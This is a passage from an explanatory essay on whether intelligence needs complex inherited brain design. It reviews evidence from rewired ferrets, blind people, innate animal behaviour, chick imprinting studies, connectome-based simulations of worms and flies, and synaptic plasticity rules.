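*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, offers an explanation for the pattern. It divides the brain into two closely interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum (a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions). It stores and updates what an animal learns about the world. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a nearby region called the pallidum. It runs inherited reflexes, keeps the body working and determines what the animal finds rewarding or unpleasant.

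According to the preprint, evolution enlarged the two subsystems in different ways. It expresses the difference as a power law:

T = k × Nᵃ

In the equation T = kN^a, T is the number of neuron types in a region, N is the number of neurons, and k and a are constants. If a were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about 1.6 times as many types (10^0.2). If a were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many. These values are illustrative, but the preprint puts a below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. A larger cortex mostly has more copies of the same types of cells, much as AI developers enlarge a network without rewriting its code.

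The steering subsystem can't grow by copying, because each of its jobs has its own rules. To swallow, for example, an animal has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with its breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. More copies of the swallowing circuit wouldn't help it sneeze. The preprint compares such circuits to the part of a company's software that handles tax codes, where a programmer has to write each rule and exception separately.

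The preprint also compares the steering subsystem to an AI system's reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each outcome earns. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and developed its strategies from that signal. Animals have far more things to pursue and avoid. Researchers have produced thirst, itching or nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells.

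If this division is right, much of the brain's inherited variety has more to do with goals and survival than with the ability to solve new problems. That would weaken the premise that intelligence depends on all the brain's complexity. But goals also affect how well an animal learns. The preprint lists curiosity and social bonding among the innate drives, and a child without either would explore less and learn less from other people. A defender of the complexity argument can therefore argue that human intelligence depends on an elaborate reward function as well as a learning algorithm. It is unclear how elaborate that function must be for intelligence, as opposed to survival and raising children.

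The evidence for the explanation is also less direct than the evidence for the pattern. The atlases show which genes a cell uses, but they only indirectly support the claim that the cortex has few cell types because it runs a general-purpose algorithm. The preprint doesn't independently confirm Byrnes's views either, since it credits him with inspiring the idea of the subsystems and thanks him for help with the writing. Marblestone, a former critic of uniformity, gives Byrnes's account of the two subsystems some support, calling it "a remarkable synthesis" in Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*. But he can accept the division without accepting that the whole cortex runs one algorithm.

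### How much of the brain learns from scratch

Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. He means that a region's output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only as the animal learns, which may begin in the womb. He got this figure by deciding which regions learn this way and adding up their volumes. The cortex and striatum account for about 80% of the brain and the cerebellum for about 10%. His earlier estimate was 96%, but he lowered it after deciding that the pallidum and the thalamus (which relays signals to the cortex) didn't clearly count as learning from scratch.

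The figure therefore depends on how Byrnes classifies the regions, and nobody has measured it directly. It is also a poor measure of complexity, because the remaining tenth contains much of the brain's variety of cell types. It doesn't imply that the learning is simple, either. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would still fit his definition, although he doesn't think the cortex is like that.

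Byrnes bases one of his arguments on the wiring of granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. The genome is too small to specify each one's connections, and genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a similar structure. Byrnes infers that the connections are random at a small scale. If they are, the cells that receive the mixed signals can't have built-in responses suited to what each signal means, so they have to learn them.

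This argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where granule cells are common in some areas and scarce in others, and where the wiring less clearly starts out random. The genome's limited size doesn't rule out useful innate wiring, since Shuvaev and colleagues showed that a compact set of rules can give an artificial network fairly accurate weights before any training.

Byrnes also has to explain why the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience if they don't learn from scratch. He distinguishes a learning algorithm, which may adjust millions of values, from a circuit that keeps track of one or a few. For instance, mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because a connection in the hypothalamus gets stronger. The connection works rather like a counter, and a larger version wouldn't learn to do anything new.

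In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes lists people who would reject his hypothesis, including Cosmides, Tooby and other evolutionary psychologists, who think the cortex contains many inherited modules. Other researchers describe evolution as a kind of pretraining, which leaves the cortex able to do useful things before it has any experience. Byrnes counts Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, among others, on his side. He says most neuroscientists haven't considered the question in these terms, so it is hard to tell what the majority would think.

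The phrase "from scratch" is also hard to apply to a developing brain, where some neurons are still moving into place and forming connections when others have already begun to change in response to activity. No single moment separates building from learning, unlike in an artificial network, where an engineer sets the starting weights and then begins training. Byrnes's definition avoids some of this problem because it depends on whether a region was useful before it learned, but researchers still have to establish that for each region.

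### A scaled-up primate brain

Comparing species is another way to look for special machinery. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop the counting method behind the figure of 86 billion neurons, argued in 2012 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Larger rodent brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so a rodent species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as heavy. In primates, the brain would be only about ten times as heavy. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms, but a human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, roughly what the primate pattern predicts.

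The total number of neurons in a brain isn't enough to explain intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel therefore attributes human abilities largely to the number of neurons in the cortex, where humans have more than any other primate.

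Her comparison, like the short time since humans and chimpanzees split, suggests that evolution mainly enlarged what apes already had. However, human neuron counts have wide margins of error, so it is hard to say how closely humans fit the primate pattern. More importantly, counting cells can't detect a change in how they connect. Marcus and colleagues point to studies that found a marked increase in the complexity of gene activity in the human frontal lobe, as they would expect if a new kind of circuit had recently evolved there. But gene activity could differ for reasons unrelated to computation, so neither cell counts nor gene activity settles whether humans have a new mechanism.

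### Intelligence without a layered cortex

Birds are a better test of whether intelligence needs the anatomy of the mammalian brain. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no six-layered neocortex. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of neurons.

Crows and parrots nevertheless solve difficult problems. New Caledonian crows make tools from twigs and leaves. In experiments by Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), ravens chose and kept a tool that was useless at the time but that they would need for a task up to 17 hours later. Many researchers regard this as planning. However, Lind (2018) showed that a computer model that learns only by association, linking situations and actions to later rewards, could produce similar behaviour. If ravens learn this way too, their performance is evidence that a simple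 learning rule can produce behaviour that looks like planning.

Birds fit many neurons into a small space. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted about 1.2 billion in a raven's pallium, roughly as many as in the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is more than three times as heavy. This fits Herculano-Houzel's emphasis on neuron numbers, and shows that a brain doesn't need to be large or have a layered cortex to support fairly flexible behaviour.

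Birds and mammals don't necessarily think by completely different means. Stacho and colleagues (2020) found that nerve fibres in the sensory parts of the pallium of pigeons and barn owls run at right angles to one another, somewhat like the layers and columns of the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals may have inherited a similar circuit from their common ancestor or evolved similar circuits separately. Separate evolution would suggest that such circuits are a good solution that evolution can reach from different starting points. If the circuits work differently, at least two designs can support complex problem-solving.

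In either case, complex problem-solving doesn't require a six-layered cortex, which weakens the argument from human anatomy that a machine must copy one. But a raven's brain is also a complex product of evolution, so its abilities don't rule out the broader claim that intelligence needs some kind of complex design.

### Inferring an algorithm from anatomy

Birds illustrate the general problem that different structures can carry out the same computation, and similar structures can carry out different ones. A sorting program gives the same answer on chips with quite different designs, while one of two identical memory chips might hold a novel and the other a spreadsheet.

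In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated an old processor that ran video games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and could record the activity of every one. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, some were essential for only one game. These transistors performed some basic operation that the other games happened not to need, so a researcher who called them the Donkey Kong transistors would be mistaken. The methods found plenty of structure but did not explain how the processor worked.

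A brain's anatomy may reveal more than a microprocessor's because the brain's wiring reflects what it has learned. Anatomy can also rule out some possibilities, since an area can't use information that never reaches it, and a circuit with random connections can't hold inherited knowledge in those connections. Repeated tissue suggests a short set of building instructions, which is relevant to the claim that intelligence needs much inherited design.

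However, a learning algorithm is a rule for how synapses change, and a map of a brain at one moment doesn't show which activity made a synapse stronger or weaker. Two cortical areas might follow the same plasticity rule or different ones, whether or not their cells and layout match. To find out, researchers have to change the input an area receives or record its synapses as they change.

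## Rewired, damaged and newborn brains

In the best-known experiment that changed a cortical area's input, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. If cortical uniformity is right, the auditory cortex should have been able to learn to process sight.

### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

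Signals from the eyes and ears pass through separate relay stations in the thalamus on their way to the cortex. One day after the ferrets' birth, the researchers cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory relay and removed part of the midbrain where many fibres from the eyes normally end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex through connections the researchers had left intact.

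In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle lie together, and the preferred angles are arranged like the spokes of a wheel around points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for the same arrangement in rewired ferrets. They used 17 adult animals, six of them rewired, and compared maps of four rewired auditory cortices with those of three normal visual cortices.

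| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of neurons for one angle | strong | equally strong | no response to visual patterns found |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none found |
| Patches of neurons linked to a single spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of these links | side to side | side to side | front to back |

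The individual neurons were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the pattern of incoming signals had significantly shaped the wiring, within limits. Some of the crudeness may not be due to the cortex, because the rewired pathway gets most of its signals from a different type of cell in the eye. Earlier recordings by Roe, Pallas and colleagues also showed that each neuron in the rewired cortex responded to a larger part of the scene than one in a normal visual cortex.

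To test whether the rest of the brain could use the map of angles, Sur's group rewired one side of the brain in ferrets and left the other side normal. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, they trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, so they treated the signal as a light even though it had arrived in the auditory cortex. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets became much worse at detecting lights on that side but could still detect sounds. The ferrets' choice to go left shows only how they classified the signal, although Mind Hacks takes it as evidence of what they experienced.

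The rewired ferrets could tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though their vision was less sharp than that of normal ferrets. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* says the behavioural tests covered "only very gross aspects of vision", and treats the results as limited support for common learning principles. Mao and Pallas (2012) found that the new visual input made neurons in rewired auditory cortex less sensitive to sound and less precisely tuned to its pitch.

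### Makin and Krakauer's three criteria

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed the ferret experiments along with many other famous cases in which a brain area seems to have changed its job. They argue that this doesn't really happen at any age. To count as reorganisation, they say, a change has to meet three criteria:

1. The area receives an input it doesn't normally receive. (For an area that controls movement, a new output counts instead.)
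2. The area performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal animal.
3. The rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour.

They attribute most cases to ordinary plasticity in existing connections. One of their examples is the part of a mouse's cortex where each whisker has its own patch. After a small stroke destroyed one whisker's patch, nearby neurons did not switch to that whisker. Neurons outside the patch that already responded to that whisker began to respond more strongly, but only when researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it.

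The ferrets come closer to meeting the criteria than any other case in the review. The auditory cortex received a new input, although only because of surgery, and developed a map of angles. But Makin and Krakauer point out that detecting a light doesn't require such a map. They think the auditory cortex may simply have applied its existing general ability to detect signals to a new kind of signal. They quote Sur's group, which suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

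Experiments on hamsters partly address the point about angles, because they show that a rewired cortex can support a behaviour that depends on them. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, researchers developed the rewiring method in hamsters as well as ferrets. Hamsters normally need their visual cortex to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones. Rewired hamsters learned to do this without the normal visual pathway, and lost the ability when researchers damaged their auditory cortex.

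It is also unclear how new the visual input was. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons there respond to visual stimuli, alone or together with sound. Sharma and colleagues found no visual activity when they imaged the primary auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but their method measures patches of tissue and could miss scattered neurons.

Makin and Krakauer's explanation is compatible with a shared learning algorithm. If the auditory cortex can process sight because it already works like the visual cortex, then at least those two areas have a good deal in common, as Mountcastle and Hawkins would expect. But the explanation does undermine the idea that any piece of cortex can learn anything. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure, would have processed signals from the eyes as well as the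 auditory cortex did.

Even a general-purpose cortex wouldn't show that a machine can do without inherited design. The rewired tissue still had its usual layers, neuron types and plasticity rules, and it belonged to a ferret with normal drives and a mostly normal brain. The experiments suggest that evolution didn't have to design separate learning machinery for sight and hearing, but the shared machinery may still be complicated.

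### The visual cortex of people born blind

Blindness from birth is a less artificial version of the experiment. Parts of blind people's visual cortex become active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Cohen and colleagues (1997) used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of blind readers' heads, and the readers made twice as many errors. Later researchers found activity in the same region during tasks involving language, numbers and memory, which are much less like vision than touch is.

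Makin and Krakauer give several reasons to doubt that the visual cortex has taken on new work:

- The activity may come from connections that everyone has but that sight normally drowns out.
- Most of it is in higher visual areas, and some of these respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. When sighted people learned to read Braille with their fingers, they also used an area that normally recognises written words.
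- These areas seem to keep their specialities. One that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel the shape of a hand.
- The effects of magnetic pulses spread through the brain, so the disruption may not have come from the visual cortex itself.

They also cite children born with dense cataracts who gained sight through surgery, some as old as 12. These children could see something immediately and were susceptible to a common visual illusion about the lengths of lines, which would be surprising if touch or language had taken over their visual cortex. However, some light may have reached their eyes before surgery, and seeing something immediately doesn't mean they had normal vision.

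Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) defend the opposite position in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. Marina Bedny had argued in 2017 that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on a wide range of unrelated functions. She and her colleagues accept that some areas keep the same speciality in blind people. But they note that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond to the grammar of sentences, which is hard to describe as the same task with a different input. They suggest that these areas receive many signals from regions involved in reasoning and language, and that without competing input from the eyes, those signals determine what the areas learn to do.

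Makin and Krakauer had already considered this kind of evidence and thought it allowed too many other explanations. For example, a sentence with harder grammar also demands more attention and memory. Bedny's case would be much stronger if disrupting a small part of the visual cortex impaired blind people's grammar and nothing else. Both sides think that inherited connections restrict what an area can do, but they disagree about how many different functions the same connections allow.

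### Deaf cats

Experiments on deaf cats can test cause and effect more directly, because researchers can switch off a brain area temporarily by cooling it. Lomber and colleagues (2010) compared three deaf cats with three hearing ones on a range of visual tasks. The deaf cats were better only at locating things at the edge of their vision and detecting motion. Cooling one part of their auditory cortex removed the advantage in locating things, and cooling another removed the advantage in detecting motion. Their other visual abilities were unaffected.

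The area that helped deaf cats locate things by sight normally helps cats locate sounds. Makin and Krakauer infer that it computes location in both cases, using a different sense. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, which handles more basic features of sound, made no difference. In another study, neither deaf nor hearing cats could do a visual task when researchers cooled a visual area, so the auditory cortex could not replace that area. These results fit specialised areas better than an all-purpose cortex, although "computing location" is itself a fairly general job. The deaf cats also had normal visual wiring, so the results don't show what the auditory cortex would do if it received strong visual input from birth, as in the ferrets.

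### Language without a left temporal lobe

In most adults, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, and a stroke there often causes lasting difficulties with speech. A woman known as EG has lacked most of her left temporal lobe, which normally contains language areas, probably since birth. Her language and other cognitive abilities are nevertheless intact, and her language areas are in the right hemisphere. Tuckute and colleagues (2022) found that her undamaged left frontal lobe doesn't respond to language, though it does respond to other demanding tasks. The left frontal language areas may need the left temporal ones to develop.

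EG is not unique. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody in the right perisylvian cortex after perinatal stroke* describes people who had a large stroke in the left hemisphere in infancy. Many years later, they did well on tests of grammar and comprehension, and processed sentences in areas of the right hemisphere that precisely mirror the usual ones on the left.

That precision limits what these cases show. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right hemisphere also responds to language in ordinary people, only less strongly. Some people with undamaged brains rely mainly on the right. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization of multiple specialized large-scale distributed networks* found that language was mainly on the left in 15 of 18 adults and clearly on the right in one. EG's brain may therefore have developed a capacity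 that it would have had anyway. Early damage also usually does more harm than it did in these cases, and most children who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities.

A study of EG's cerebellum gives more support to inherited organisation. Each half of the cerebellum connects mainly with the opposite side of the cortex, so many neuroscientists have thought that its language areas get their role from the cortical areas they connect with. In *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) found that EG's cerebellum mostly followed her cortex, with responses to language further to the left than in 73 of 74 typical adults. But the right half also contained an area that responded selectively to language, even though EG has no language areas in the left side of her cortex.

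Wang and colleagues found similar responses in a 14-year-old girl who was born without a left hemisphere and has no linguistic or cognitive impairment. The right half of her cerebellum responded to spoken stories in much the same places as in other people. These two cases suggest that part of the cerebellum's layout doesn't depend on its usual input from the cortex. But signals about language could still reach the right half by another route, and we can infer little from an area's location about how it learned to respond to words.

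Both cases are evidence against the claim that human language depends on every part of the normal brain's design, which is one version of the complexity argument. People can evidently lose a large part of that design and still talk, reason and learn. But the remaining hemisphere is still an enormously complicated product of evolution, and it has its own version of most of the missing parts.

### Behaviour that animals don't have to learn

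Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while deer mice, a closely related species, dig short ones without. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) gave newborn pups of each species to parents of the other, and the pups grew up to dig their own species' burrows. If their brains had begun as blank slates, they should have learned their foster parents' habits instead. Young oldfield mice were already digging at 17 days old, about ten days before deer mice start.

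Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) had earlier crossed the species and found that three regions of the genome influence the length of the entrance tunnel and a fourth influences whether there is an escape tunnel. Relatively few genetic differences can therefore change elaborate behaviour, as we would expect if genetic rules have to be short to get through the genomic bottleneck. The differences may work partly by changing how strongly a mouse wants to dig, rather than by storing a plan of the burrow.

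Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raised young zebrafish in an anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing, so their brains developed without normal neural activity. Zebrafish normally swim along with moving stripes, which helps them hold their position in a current. Once the researchers had washed out the drug, the fish did this correctly 75% to 90% of the time. Growth alone had built a working circuit, without experience adjusting its synapses.

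Other abilities are partly ready at birth and improve with use. In 2010, two groups of researchers recorded from the brains of rat pups that were just beginning to explore outside the nest, at about 16 days old. The pups already had place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, but these became more precise over the following weeks. Cells that track the direction of the head were much like an adult's from the start. Rats seem to inherit the ability to make maps, as Zador suggested.

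Human babies also start with some help in recognising faces. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) moved simple drawings in front of babies who were on average nine minutes old. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow the same features scrambled. This preference may require very little inherited knowledge. Newborns also prefer other patterns with more detail in the upper half, and a preference like that would be enough to draw their attention to faces, which they could then learn about.

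Researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by raising monkeys without letting them see faces. Sugita (2008) found that such monkeys still preferred pictures of faces to objects after up to two years. But Arcaro and colleagues (2017) found that monkeys raised in a similar way did not develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces, and looked at hands more than at faces. The studies conflict on whether a preference for faces is innate, but the second is good evidence that at least one specialised area of the cortex needs experience to form.

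Inheritance can also affect when learning happens. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* reports that ferrets develop abnormal responses in the visual cortex if they see patterns too early. More experience is therefore not always better for a developing brain, and an animal may depend on inherited timing as well as inherited circuits.

All this is strong evidence against a blank slate, and it supports Zador's view that much animal behaviour is innate. It is much weaker evidence about what intelligence requires. A wild mouse that had to learn to dig by trial and error might die before it succeeded, so natural selection would favour innate digging. Machines need not have this problem, because an engineer can let them fail thousands of times. Digging a burrow and following moving stripes are also narrow skills. The rats' ability to make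 maps is more relevant to intelligence, because it works in places that no rat has seen before.

### Raising chicks and networks on the same images

Comparisons between animals and machines are usually unfair because the two have had very different experiences. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids much of this problem by controlling everything a newly hatched chick sees. Chicks are suitable because they can walk within a day and they imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it.

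Wood (2013) raised each chick in a chamber where the only object was a computer-generated shape on a screen. For the first week, the chick saw the shape from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, one screen showed the same shape from various angles, most of them new, and another showed an unfamiliar shape. The chicks spent more time near the familiar shape. They had learned to recognise an object from new viewpoints after seeing only one object in their lives.

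Experience still mattered a great deal. Wood and Wood (2018) raised some chicks with an object that moved smoothly and others with an object whose appearance jumped from one view to another. The second group was worse at recognising the object from new angles. Chicks seem to use how views follow one another to work out which views belong to the same object, and their inherited machinery doesn't seem to be enough without suitable input.

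In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained artificial networks on those images. Some of the networks learned by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing. These networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same views as the chicks.

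This result helps opponents of the complexity argument. Networks with random starting weights learned a similar skill from similar images, so a network doesn't need a chick's inherited knowledge of objects to do this task. That counts against the common claim that animals learn from so little experience that they must start with a great deal of knowledge. But the researchers did build in simple inductive biases by choosing each network's architecture and training it to treat images close together in time as belonging together. They also trained a small additional program to read the answer from the network, while the chicks had to act on what they had learned.

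The difference matters because networks did worse when they had to behave like chicks. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put artificial agents in the virtual chambers and rewarded them for curiosity rather than for recognising anything. Some agents developed a preference for the object they grew up with, similar to imprinting. But they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, whereas nearly all the chicks recognised it from new ones. The agents also varied much more than the chicks did.

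The chicks' advantage could come from inherited circuits, a better learning rule, a body that samples the world more usefully or a stronger drive to stay near the object. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to add one feature at a time to the agents and see whether they began to recognise the object as reliably as the chicks. Running more agents of the same kind wouldn't help. Even if adding a feature made the agents as reliable as the chicks, the chicks might be learning in a different way.

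## How much is known about the way neurons learn

To explain how a chick's brain learns, researchers need to know how its neurons connect and what makes the connections change, which they can't find out by watching its behaviour. Defenders of the complexity argument often point out that researchers know little about either, which is partly true.

### The worm that nobody can fully simulate

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. John White and colleagues published the first one in 1986, of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which took 15 years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and was inadequate for the task, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical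 synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The images came from several worms, and according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), the map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

In 1985, before the full map appeared, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring already known to trace the circuit that makes a worm back away when something touches its head. They confirmed the circuit by killing neurons with a laser and seeing which worms stopped responding.

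Predicting what the whole nervous system will do is much harder, for several reasons:

- The map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its input, and researchers have electrical measurements for only a few of the cells.
- Worm neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring suggested.
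- As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so the wiring is less uniform than Zador's account implies.
- Nobody has recorded from 90% of the neurons at once. One of the largest sets of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head.

The most advanced simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's neurons and a virtual body. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a worm does, but it reproduces no other behaviour, whereas real worms also learn which smells go with food. Simeon and colleagues (2024) instead trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A more recent simulation paper, *Small-scale neural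 simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), is about running worm models on an Intel chip designed to imitate neurons.

Worms have unusual nervous systems, so the difficulty of understanding their 302 neurons is weak evidence that the human brain is beyond understanding. Many of their neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of the sharp electrical pulses, called spikes, that most neurons in larger animals use. Worms also rely unusually heavily on signals that bypass synapses. Researchers have had more success with flies in some respects, even though a fly has hundreds of times as many neurons.

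### Maps of flies and mice

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | 5,000 | Nearly the whole nervous system |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | more than 125,000 | 50 million | The brain |
| Mouse, 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Male fruit fly, 2026 | 166,000 | more than 300 million | The brain and nerve cord |

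The two fly totals aren't directly comparable, because the second map includes the nerve cord and a total depends on how certain researchers have to be before counting something as a synapse. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presents the 2024 map, gives a rounder figure of 100 million synapses for the fly brain.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model built from the female fly's map with very few extra assumptions. Every neuron follows the same rule. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down from a resting level of −52 millivolts, the effect fades within a few hundredths of a second, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Each synapse contributes up to 0.275 millivolts, so a neuron needs the equivalent of at least 26 excitatory synapses acting almost at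 once to fire. The researchers had to choose only the 0.275 figure themselves. The other numbers came from the map, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier measurements.

They then asked which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The model predicted that 11 types would. When the researchers activated each type in living flies, 10 of those 11 had this effect, compared with only four of the other 95. Randomly shuffling the strengths of the connections nearly always stopped the model from responding to sugar, so its success depended on the real wiring. Earlier research had linked one group of taste neurons with attraction to salt, but the model suggested that these neurons suppress feeding, and experiments supported this.

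Altogether, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were right. That figure is inflated by a test of 106 types of neuron, most of which have no effect on the proboscis. Answering "no" for all of them would have been right 87% of the time. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84%. It did badly with neurons that inhibit others, because its neurons are silent until activated and so have no background activity to suppress. It also leaves out neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger, and it can't learn because its connections never change.

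In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a simulated network using the mapped wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits. They left 734 numbers open and used gradient descent to find values that let the network detect motion. The simulated neurons then behaved much like the real ones. Wiring plus a task can evidently reveal a lot about what neurons do, but the training was only a way to find the missing numbers, and flies may not develop their visual systems that way. Other predictions from the fly map still need testing, including Seung's (2024) prediction, made from the wiring alone in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, that six types of neuron help flies see shapes.

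The mouse map covers a much smaller part of a much larger brain, but unlike the others, it comes with recordings of how more than 70,000 of its neurons responded to videos before the tissue was sliced. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe the data in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) report that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect than their positions alone would explain, within and between brain areas. They saw a similar pattern in artificial networks trained on a simple task. A general rule like this makes the wiring easier to describe, but it doesn't show whether similar responses lead neurons to connect or result from the connections.

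*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that learned to predict how the recorded neurons responded to videos. It could also predict their responses to kinds of images it hadn't been trained on. These predictions are useful, but they don't explain the responses.

In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and partners published a map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Because it includes the nerve cord, researchers can follow signals from the brain towards the legs and wings, which they couldn't do with the map Shiu and colleagues used. According to *Scientists map 300 million connections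 in fruit fly brain* in The New Indian Express, neurons found in only one sex are mostly in areas that combine information and make decisions.

Mapping a whole mouse brain is still a long way off, since current projects aim to map only 2% to 3% of it. One possible shortcut is to give each neuron its own genetic label and read which labels end up together at synapses. In 2026, a team at the University of Illinois used this method to map more than 1,000 mouse neurons, as Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* reports. The human map of the cubic millimetre from the epilepsy patient is also incomplete, since people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by 2025.

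All these maps come from dead tissue. To find out how synapses change, researchers have to stimulate or watch living ones.

### Hebbian learning and the timing of spikes

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. A plasticity rule of this kind is called Hebbian, and its simplest form is:

Δw = η × x × y

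Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If either neuron is silent, the synapse's strength doesn't change. By itself the rule is unstable, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which makes the synapse stronger still. Real neurons have other processes that weaken synapses or keep overall activity within limits.

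Neuroscientists know how many synapses detect that both neurons are active:

1. The sending neuron releases a chemical called glutamate, which attaches to two sorts of receptor on the receiving neuron.
2. AMPA receptors open immediately and let in a small current. NMDA receptors stay closed to most current because a magnesium ion blocks them.
3. If the receiving neuron is strongly active at the time, its voltage pushes the magnesium out, and calcium flows in through the NMDA receptors.
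4. A large rise in calcium triggers reactions that add AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the next signal has a bigger effect. A smaller and longer rise tends to remove them.

In the 1990s, experiments showed that the order of spikes can matter too. Bi and Poo (1998) grew rat neurons in a dish and made pairs of them fire 60 times with a fixed delay. If the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, the synapse got stronger. If it fired just after, the synapse got weaker. This is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and a common formula for it is:

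Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −A₋ × e^(−Δt/τ) if it fires second

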